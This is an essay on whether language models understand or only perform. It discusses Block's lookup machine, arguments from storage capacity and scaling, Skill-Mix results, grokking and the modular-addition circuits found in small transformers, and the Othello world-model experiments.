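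Cappelen and Dever would object to the bear test even if the octopus had failed it. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. A child may refuse to answer a question because an imaginary friend told her to, and nobody concludes that she has no mind. But "fallacy" is too strong. A single odd answer shows very little, but repeated failures can be evidence that a system lacks a capacity, as when an n-gram model keeps matching verbs to the wrong noun.

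In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein reject the idea that a system fed only text cannot represent the world. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by the leading philosophical theories of representation. For example, the models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models write. Checking this requires looking inside the networks, which neither Searle nor Bender and Koller did.

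Bender has not changed her position. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) lists *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, among works that warn against describing language models with words like "understanding" rather than in terms of statistics and pattern-matching. She also still argues that using language means taking part in a social practice in which speakers answer for what they say, and that a model has no such role. This is partly a claim about how people treat models, so no improvement in a model's answers could refute it.

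### A machine with every conversation in it

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. He compared it to oral examinations, which, as Rapaport notes, he thought could reveal whether a student really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no such test can establish intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason.

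An obvious problem with Turing's test is that judges are easy to fool. The 1960s chatbot behind the Eliza effect was a very simple program that looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The programmer's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are. On his opponents' behalf, he offered a better definition of conversational intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He later replaced "disposition" with "capacity", because an intelligent being might be paralysed or not feel like answering.

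The definition covers any sequence of remarks, so a system that meets it must be able to handle every question a judge could have asked. BERT doesn't meet it, because it did well on the argument test it received but would have failed if the wording had been different.

Block then imagined a machine that meets it without any intelligence. A judge and a machine can type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose that programmers go through them all and record on a tape those in which the machine's side is sensible throughout. When the judge types a remark, the machine searches the tape for a conversation that starts with it and sends the next line. When the judge types again, the machine searches for a conversation that starts with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same possibility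 in 1956, but Block developed it into a full argument.

A question about two and a half seconds exposes LOOK-UP because its list has a gap there. Block's machine can't be exposed this way, because its list has no gaps for a conversation of up to an hour. Block still thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the only intelligence on display was its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. He denied that this view was chauvinist, because it rules out only one way of producing sensible answers. The Martians, who also appear in Block's paper, could still think, however strange their psychology.

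Searle thought the size of the rule book in the Chinese room didn't matter, but Block's machine can do without intelligence only because it is so big.

### Adding twenty numbers

Nobody could build it, and computer scientists have made a serious objection out of this. Hector Levesque, writing in 2009, used a simpler task than conversation, which was adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Imagine a book that lists every such problem along with the answer. If numbers can begin with zeros, there are $10^{10}$ of them, and any of these can go in each of the twenty places, so the number of entries is

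$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}.$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if the printers could fit one entry on each atom, they would need $10^{120}$ universes.

Organising the book better doesn't help much. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so the book could list each group of twenty only once, from smallest to largest. Twenty different numbers have $20!$ possible orders, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so this would cut the book to around $4 \times 10^{181}$ entries. The reader would also have to sort the numbers before looking them up, which is already a small computation.

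The method taught at school for adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes about two hundred steps, because there are ten columns with about twenty additions in each, plus some carrying. The instructions fit on a page. Any physical system that reliably gives the right sum for any twenty such numbers must be computing it by some method, because it can't be reading the answers from a list.

Levesque answered Searle with a thought experiment about a man who can't add, in a room with a book that tells him which digits to write down. The question is whether he could memorise the book, give all the right answers and still not know how to add. Perhaps he could if the book were a list, but no such list can exist. Any book that fits in the room must contain a method, and once the man has memorised the method he can add, whether or not he realises it. Levesque concluded that Searle's answer to the systems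 reply doesn't work. Searle could still say that the man doesn't know the marks stand for numbers. That may be so, but the man has much more than a list would give him, because his procedure gives correct answers to problems nobody has ever seen.

Stuart Shieber had applied the same reasoning to conversation in 2007. A rough calculation shows how quickly the list gets out of hand. Suppose that at each point in the judge's remarks only four words, on average, could sensibly come next. After 133 words the judge could have said any of

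$$4^{133} \approx 10^{80}$$

different things, or about one for every atom. People can say that many words in about a minute.

Shieber compared the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure in which someone checks a claim by asking random questions that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong. The comparison explains how a short test can rule out the possibility that a machine is using a stored list of answers. If a machine had stored a trillion of Levesque's sums, the chance that it had stored one the examiner picked at random would be $10^{12}/10^{200}$, or 1 in $10^{188}$, so a single correct answer would be enough to convince anyone that it wasn't looking up the answers.

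In 2011 Aaronson argued more generally that philosophers should consider how the resources needed for a task grow with its size. An extra ten-digit number multiplies the length of Levesque's book by ten billion, but adds only about ten steps to the school method. A philosopher who says both would work "in principle" leaves out the most important difference between them.

So no real system of feasible size is Block's machine. Researchers have measured the storage capacity of real models at a few bits per weight, and at that rate GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not hold anything like such a list. A model that can keep up a conversation on any subject must be computing many of its answers rather than looking them up. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about a small network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The game has far too many positions for the network to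 memorise them all, but its moves are mostly legal.

Ruling out a stored list of answers doesn't show that a model understands, because the model could still be computing its answers by any method from a crude rule to Newton's laws. For example, the rule "match the verb to the nearest noun" fits on one line and applies to sentences nobody has written before, but it produces "the keys to the cabinet is" instead of "the keys to the cabinet are."

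Addition is also an unusually favourable case for the argument, because only the exact answer is right. In conversation a vague reply is often good enough, as the secretary's talk with the chatbot showed. The calculation about random questions applies only if the questions are random, but most people ask about common illnesses and famous battles, and exam questions tend to resemble those of previous years. A system could do well for a long time by storing answers to many of these questions and filling the gaps with rough rules.

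Block answered the complaint about size by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, then anything with that capacity would be intelligent, even a machine too large for our universe. Similarly, defining gold as yellow metal would be wrong even if no other yellow metal existed.

That is a good defence against a definition, but it means the example can't show most of what people wanted it to show. Block's machine shows that performing well and understanding are not the same thing. It gives no reason to suspect that any actual language model performs well without understanding, because no actual model could work the same way. The claim that good enough performance requires understanding is therefore false as a matter of logic, but it might be true of every machine anyone could build.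 The size of Levesque's book doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that every system small enough to build that performs well enough works by tracking how the parts of its subject depend on one another.

### Why a doctor might care

Many people who use language models don't care whether the models understand, as long as the answers are good. Rapaport comes close to this view when he argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent, although he doesn't think they should take its answers at face value. Queloz and Beckmann call those who dismiss the question "indifferentists". They argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model's output will end up bringing back the concept of understanding "in all but name". They call this the reintroduction argument, and direct it at both indifferentists and people who want to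 describe models only in statistical terms.

One example is a doctor deciding whether to believe a model's unexpected diagnosis of a puzzling patient. She tries to decide without using the word "understanding". A mathematical description of the model doesn't help her, because numbers pass through layers and come out as probabilities whether the diagnosis is excellent or ludicrous. Saying that the model only matches patterns doesn't settle the question either, because some patterns are worth trusting and others aren't, and she still has to find out which kind this is. For instance, textbooks often describe the pain of a torn aorta as "tearing". A model that had learned to react to that word would do well on exam questions but might miss a patient who described the pain differently. The doctor needs a model that responds to signs of the disease however the patient describes them.

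She could look at the model's record instead. It may have scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but another model could get the same score by relying on superficial cues. Its record with real patients, especially patients like hers, would be better evidence. But which patients are like hers depends on what is causing the symptoms, which she is consulting the model to find out.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that she therefore has to ask about the process that produced the answer. She has to ask whether the model's diagnosis would change if the facts that make a difference to the disease changed, but stay the same if only irrelevant details changed. She also has to ask whether the diagnosis fits with what the model says about the course of the illness and its treatment, and whether the model has reduced many cases to an underlying rule. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of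 understanding, and the first is close to Woodward's question of what would have happened if things had been different. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a critic who relies on such questions has effectively conceded the debate.

This argument may show that reliability matters without showing that understanding does. Doctors trust thermometers, and nobody thinks that a thermometer understands fever. If the doctor knew that the model was right about this patient, she would not need to know how it had reached the answer. She wants a correct diagnosis, and understanding matters to her because it is evidence that she will get one.

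Abstract understanding and statistical competence can even diverge, as they did when LOOK-UP scored higher than EQUATION on the original test. A clinic that sees thousands of routine cases a year can judge a model by how often it has been right, as it would judge a thermometer. That record is useful as long as new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and people can often tell that they do.

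Because her patient is not a routine case, the doctor needs a reason to expect success that doesn't depend on similar past cases. The most obvious reason is that the model tracks how causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, which is very close to understanding in the sense used here. So the reintroduction argument succeeds against the claim that the distinction doesn't matter, at least where people use models on unfamiliar problems. It shows that some difference of this sort matters to the doctor, but not which side of it any particular model is on.

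The argument is less successful against people who object to the word "understanding" for other reasons. Searle could accept every distinction the doctor makes and still deny that the model knows what "aorta" refers to. Bender could accept them too and say that the model, unlike the doctor, isn't answerable for the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann allow that the concept that returns may be only a "recognisable" descendant of the ordinary one, and their definition for AI concerns the mechanisms that produce a model's output. A critic who accepts the distinction but rejects the word agrees with them that it matters how the model reached its answer, but still disagrees about meaning or responsibility.

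The doctor can't inspect those mechanisms, and asking the model to explain itself is not a safe substitute. Queloz and Beckmann warn that the ability to explain a task and the ability to do it are less closely connected in language models than in people. But she can describe the same patient in different words and see whether the diagnosis changes.

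## What learning theory predicts

Testing a model shows only what that model has learned. Learning theorists ask more generally what any network must have learned if it predicts text well. If good prediction required a grasp of how things depend on one another, the claim that performance requires understanding would follow from how people train language models, and nobody would have to look inside one to check.

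### What the loss measures

The usual measure of how badly a model predicts is its cross-entropy loss. Each time the model predicts a word, it incurs a penalty of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

bits, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if the model gave that word a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave it 1/4, and close to zero if it was almost certain. The loss is the average penalty over a long text.

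Suppose that half of the people who write "I take my tea with" continue with "milk", a quarter with "lemon" and a quarter with "sugar". A model with exactly these probabilities still has an average penalty of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits},$$

because it can't know who is writing. A model that has milk and sugar the wrong way round averages 1.75 bits. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call the unavoidable part of the loss entropy (here 1.5 bits) and the rest excess entropy (here 0.25). Only the excess reflects something that the model hasn't learned.

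Their example is a 1971 sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers are sure that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of one bit, all of it excess. Language models performed at about that level in 2016.

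The loss falls in a regular way as models grow. For a family of models called Chinchilla, researchers fitted the formula

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. It uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The 1.61 is an estimate of the entropy of the text, and the other two terms are excess. Going from 100 billion training tokens to a trillion cuts the last term from 0.34 to 0.18, but the total loss falls by less than a tenth. A small improvement in the total can therefore hide a large one in the part that matters. The formula is a curve fitted to experiments, and its constants hold only for one design and one way of training.

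### The last bits

The essayist Gwern used this measure in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to argue that prediction eventually requires understanding. By his count, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces the loss to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it a little below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

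Once a model has learned the easy patterns, further gains are tiny because the remaining errors are rare. Gwern gives the example of a 73-character sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability adds one bit of error, or about 0.014 bits per character. Calling a character dead ten sentences after saying he is alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that a model near that level has already learned everything easy and can improve only by learning about causes, logic and what people are thinking. He concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

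This argument is hard to fault as a claim about ideal prediction, provided that the predictor is too small to be a list of all possible texts. A text can contain any "what if" question followed by its answer, and an ideal predictor would have to predict all of those answers as well as anyone could. But no actual model is ideal. Gwern wrote that the argument had never struck him as convincing, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind only when he saw how well GPT-3 performed.

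His worry about literal facts remains. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on remembering which characters are dead, and that a model incurs one extra bit of loss on each of those tokens because it doesn't keep track. Learning to do so would lower its loss by 0.0001 bits per token. Learning the names of several thousand minor footballers might lower it by the same amount, and the argument does not establish which the training algorithm will find first. Arora and Goyal note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks.

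### How much a model can store

A model could also predict its training text well by storing it. Researchers can measure whether it has enough room to do so.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports on small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from 2,048 options. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. The sequences contain no pattern to learn, so any fall in the loss must come from memorization. The models memorized at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many sequences they were trained on. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

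Their example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters could hold

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits},$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. A token is roughly four characters of English, which makes the training text about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. (Morris and colleagues put the text at around 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.) Compression narrows the gap without closing it. If Chinchilla's floor of 1.61, or about 2.3 bits per token, is roughly right for this text too, then even a perfect compressor would need

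$$15 \times 10^{12} \times 2.3 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits},$$

or about 4.4 terabytes. That is still some 1,200 times what the model can hold.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues prove that a model can't memorise more information than it contains. The number of bits needed to represent a model is its number of parameters times the bits in each (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*). At 32 bits per parameter, the model takes up 32 gigabytes, and the compressed text is still well over a hundred times larger.

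The newest measurements would lower the estimate but don't overturn it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the usual assumption that storage grows in proportion to size. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to recall up to 49,920 random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". The width that a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but in the largest case 99% of the parameters were in the table that turns each name into a list of numbers. Counting that table, storage levelled off at a little over 2 bits per parameter. That figure is close to an earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and would reduce the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity to about 2 gigabytes.

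So a model of this size can't have stored most of its training text word for word. But at 2.3 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 12 billion tokens, or some 90,000 novels, if the model stored nothing else. Limited capacity is even weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a shortcut takes up so little space. Nobody has measured how many bits a rule like "match the verb to the nearest noun" occupies, but if it were a thousand, the model would have room for almost 29 million such rules.

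Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. One explanation is that a model with no space left has to share information between passages. With enough training text, the models became no better at completing passages from that text than new ones. Because the experiment excluded repetition, this result does not extend to famous speeches and software licences, which appear on the internet thousands of times.

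But anything that helps with new text counts as generalisation in this experiment, including the fact that "is" often follows "the cabinet".

Basareh and colleagues found that a network may even fail to use regularities that would save it space. Some of their data had a pattern, such as a relation that always holds in both directions (if Ann is Beth's sibling, Beth is Ann's). The networks could recall these facts with a smaller width than they needed for random facts, but only after the researchers carefully tuned many training settings. When they tuned just two, as earlier studies had, the networks needed the same width for both kinds of facts. The experiment tested only recall of the training facts, so it doesn't show whether the narrower networks would have applied the pattern to a new pair of siblings.

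### More combinations than sentences

Another argument is based on the number of possible skill combinations. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000, while a training corpus might contain 50 billion sentences. A model that can handle a fair share of these combinations must therefore handle many that were not in its training data.

Arora and Goyal tried to prove that scaling brings this about. They assume that every piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. They also assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a piece, and that its errors on these questions closely track its excess entropy. They then apply the scaling law, under which a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves excess entropy.

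The main step of the proof starts with a model that makes mistakes on 10% of the pieces. Because skills are scattered over the pieces at random, for most skills this 10% can't contain a large share of the cases, so the model is guaranteed a certain competence at most skills. Scaling up tenfold reduces the mistakes to 5% of the pieces. If the pieces are then joined two at a time, at most 10% of the joined pieces contain a mistake, as before, but each one involves twice as many skills. The same theorem therefore gives the guarantee for pairs of skills that it previously gave for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

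The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a language that fits the assumptions, and the theory leaves "skill" undefined. Competence at a skill means answering the questions correctly on text from the same source as the training data. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that this leaves out performance on a different kind of text. BERT's reliance on the word "not" would count as a skill because it worked on the original test, even though it failed when the test was changed.

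In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea experimentally. They listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, picked a topic and several skills at random, and asked a model for a few sentences that used them all. They requested, for example, a passage about duelling that combined self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote as a duellist who called his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground, said he was nimble like most others of his reputation, and claimed that any defeat would be due to uneven ground. When the researchers took the test themselves, with four skills per question, they needed more than seven minutes for each answer.

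GPT-4 got full marks on 68% of the combinations of three skills, 36% of those of five and 29% of those of six. On combinations of three, GPT-3.5 got full marks on 20% and Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 2%. A combination counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-4 also did the grading, but its marks differed from the average of five human graders by less than those graders differed from one another.

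In a stricter version, the researchers removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit when a model mentioned a skill by name. GPT-4's score fell to 12% with five skills and 8% with six. The researchers then estimated how often such combinations would occur in a large public collection of web text. Five-skill combinations would occur at most 0.07 times each, so GPT-4 could have seen no more than about 7% of them. Even if it had solved all of those, the other five percentage points of its score must have come from combinations it had not seen. With six skills, it could have seen only about 0.1% of the combinations.

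The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. They also had to substitute a public collection for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not released. If the real corpus was twice as large as that collection, the evidence from five skills would not hold. The evidence from six is much stronger, because it would hold unless the corpus was about eighty times as large.

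Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that much smaller models could learn to combine skills. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4, each using up to three skills. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The tests combined skills of other kinds, such as logic and physical knowledge, which the training texts had shown only one at a time. LLaMA-2's success rate with three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's rose from 8% to 49%. Training LLaMA-2 only on texts with single skills had almost no effect on its score with three. Training on combinations had apparently taught it something about combining skills in general, though it still succeeded with five skills only 2% of the time.

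These results count against the idea that a model can produce only combinations it has seen. Yu and colleagues call this going beyond "stochastic parrots", but a stochastic parrot could also produce new combinations, and some Skill-Mix answers do look stitched together. One answer about sewing compares stitches to musical notes, then uses that comparison to bring in birdsong as the required red herring. The duellist's boast is more impressive because one comparison serves as both the metaphor and the physics.

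### Variety in the training tasks

Whether a network stores answers or learns a method also depends on how varied its training is. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed this with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In each problem, the network saw several lists of numbers, each with a result calculated by multiplying the numbers by hidden weights, adding them up and including a little random noise. It then had to predict the result for another list. The researchers drew one set of weights for each problem from a pool whose size they controlled.

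With a small pool, the network behaved as though it had memorised the pool and was picking the weights that best fitted the examples. It did badly when the weights came from outside the pool. Once the pool passed a certain size, the network behaved like a standard statistical method that works for any weights, and it could solve new problems of this type. It learned this general method even though memorising the pool would still have given slightly better predictions on the training problems.

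Gwern describes something similar in video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels of the game CoinRun learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. Networks that learn modular addition can memorise their examples long before they switch to computing the answers.

If language models work in the same way, scale helps partly because more text usually means more varied text. But the internet is far more varied on some subjects than on others. It contains a huge number of different sums but perhaps only a few worked examples of an obscure tax rule. A model might have passed the threshold for arithmetic but not for the tax rule, and whether it understands or memorises would then depend on the subject. This is a guess based on small networks and one family of problems. Even the "new" problems in the regression experiment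 were of the same type as the old ones.

### What a low loss leaves open

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, since functions can agree on every example and differ everywhere else. Two different rules for verb agreement, for instance, can both produce "The key is on the table". A network will favour some functions over others, but researchers have to inspect or test the network to find out which, because they can't determine this from its loss on familiar text.

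A program that added up the distance an object falls in each hundredth of a second would give nearly the same answers as EQUATION. But the difference between two methods matters when one fails on new cases and the other doesn't.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think language models are on the wrong side of that difference and that scale can't change that. They write that scale "delivers coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access". On this view, a bigger model has been trained on more cases and fills the gaps between them more smoothly, but it is no closer to knowing what is true.

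Suppose LOOK-UP fills the gaps in its list by averaging the neighbouring entries. If these are 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, its answer for two and a half will be 31.9 metres, where the formula gives 30.7. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the largest error between entries falls to about a centimetre, and on most questions nobody could tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION. But if the list stops at five seconds, LOOK-UP still can't answer for ten, however close together the entries are. Inside the range of the examples, coverage can give nearly the same answers as understanding, so a low loss on ordinary text can't rule out coverage.

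Whether language models are like this is a separate question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue from a description of the models, not from measurements. They treat text generation as a random walk on a graph of words, in which the model moves from word to word by learned probabilities and nothing distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They say that adding data and parameters refines the probabilities but "does not alter the underlying computation".

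The random-walk description is accurate, but it leaves out how the system arrives at the probabilities, which is what matters. A calculator that prints a sum one digit at a time also moves from symbol to symbol. The claim about computation is true of the network's architecture, which stays the same as training data are added. But in the regression experiment, at least, a larger pool of problems changed the procedure that the trained network carries out. Nobody has shown that every increase in scale has this effect, but the claim that none does is an assumption.

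Another question is what a model interpolates between. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in various texts, such as nouns and verbs, with invented ones and asked models to translate the result into normal English. They kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words such as "in" and "the". To make sure that the models hadn't seen the originals, they used texts such as a sports article published the same day. In that article, an American football player's "88 receptions for 884 yards" became "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the phrase exactly and identified the subject of the passage as a one-year deal for $12 million.

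The invented words had never appeared near other words, so the model can't have relied on which content words tend to appear together. It must have used patterns that stay the same when the vocabulary changes, which is abstraction in a fairly strong sense. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of real intelligence rather than an alternative to it.

The translations were still far from perfect. Gemini named the wrong teams and translated a complaint about seven years of relative mediocrity as "steady growth". In another test, ChatGPT turned a question about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into one about a flavour enhancer. With the single word "Netherlands" restored, its translation came very close to the original, except that the pork became beef. The models identified the kind of situation and guessed the details, as a system that interpolates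 between situations would. These cases are illustrative, and the full results are still to come.

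## Small models whose task is fully known

When a language model turns a nonsense version of a sports report back into English, nobody can write down the rule it should have learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on a task whose rule they know completely. They can test the network on cases it hasn't seen and look inside it for the rule. If they find something that looks like the rule, they can alter it and see whether the network's answers change.

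### Learning an addition table

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after ten is one. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because the total goes back to zero whenever it reaches 12. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of this kind of arithmetic, mostly modulo 97, with some entries left out. Each number was an arbitrary symbol with no digits, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network could fill in the blanks only by learning how each symbol behaved in other equations, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

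In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of a division table. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all of those equations right. Its score on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose close to 100% after nearly a million steps. They called this "grokking", a science-fiction word for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

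Networks did not generalise on some tables. When the formula was $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network only memorised the equations it was trained on, even when these made up 95% of the table. Longer training might have changed this, since Power and colleagues stopped at a fixed number of steps. But within the same limit, the same kind of network did generalise on a table that used division when the second number was odd and subtraction when it was even.

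### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those sums, and began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

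The network had arranged the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. It mainly used five circles, and the turn from one number to the next was different on each. On the first circle, it was 14/113 of a full turn.

For example, 70 + 80 is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. On the first circle, 70 lies at 70 × 14 = 980 steps of 1/113 of a turn. Without the complete turns, that is 76/113 of the way round, and 80 lies at 103/113. Adding the two rotations gives 179/113, which is one complete turn and another 66/113. The number 37 also lies at 66/113, so the rotation gives the right answer.

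The network never writes down an angle. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and Nanda and colleagues found that it combined them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ by how closely its position matches the combined rotation. On the circle with step $k/113$, the score is

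$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

One circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers lie very close to the right one. On the first circle 45 is at 65/113, right next to 37. On the second circle it is almost directly opposite. If all five circles count equally, the scores for the two answers are:

| Step, in 113ths of a turn | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
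|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

To test whether the network relied on these circles, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of its output. The predictions got much worse when they removed any one circle's contribution. When they kept only the five circles' contributions, the predictions improved and the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output seems to have been mostly noise.

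Once the researchers knew the procedure, they could track how it developed during training. They measured how well the network would do on all sums using only the five circles, and on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes, its answers to those sums depended increasingly on the circles, but its performance on new sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly only when weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers.

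The network shifted gradually from storing answers to computing them, but its test scores changed abruptly. Someone who tested it after 9,000 passes would have said that it had only memorised the answers, although most of the circuit was already there. The memorised answers and the rule for computing them existed side by side in the network, and the researchers could delete the rule and see how well the network did with the memorised answers alone. During training, the network gradually changed how much it relied on each. Someone who thinks that understanding and statistics do not differ in kind might instead have expected the memorised answers to turn into a rule by small steps, with every case in between.

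The long delay before generalisation matters less than it seems to. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, their networks improved on training sums and new sums together. These networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar, though Power and colleagues' most famous run grokked without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation on images, language and molecules, and removed the delay on arithmetic-like tasks.

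Researchers still disagree about how these networks add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and reported that slightly different networks used another, the Pizza. The Pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers and uses where the midpoint falls inside the circle to find their total. On an ordinary clock face, every pair of hours that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the totals differ. A network can compensate by using several circles. A Pizza network adding modulo 59 got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

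Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found the same Pizza-like disc in both kinds. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single algorithm behind the apparent variety. If they are right, the multiplication step in Nanda and colleagues' account needs correcting, but all sides agree about the circles. No person adds by finding midpoints inside circles, but the procedure gives correct answers to sums that weren't in the network's training data. It generalizes only within the table, because the network has no symbol for 113 or anything larger.

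### A board game learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square grid. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show which player owns each disc.

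Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, taken from games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. On new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without the games that opened on the square C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and tested it on a set that included C5 openings. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games couldn't explain the result.

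The researchers looked for the board using probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict a fact, such as the colour of the disc on E6, from the network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified roughly 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

But a network might contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, and checked whether the predicted moves were now legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the network had kept predicting moves for the old board. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach. A record of which moves tend to follow which would not help with those positions, because they had never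 occurred.

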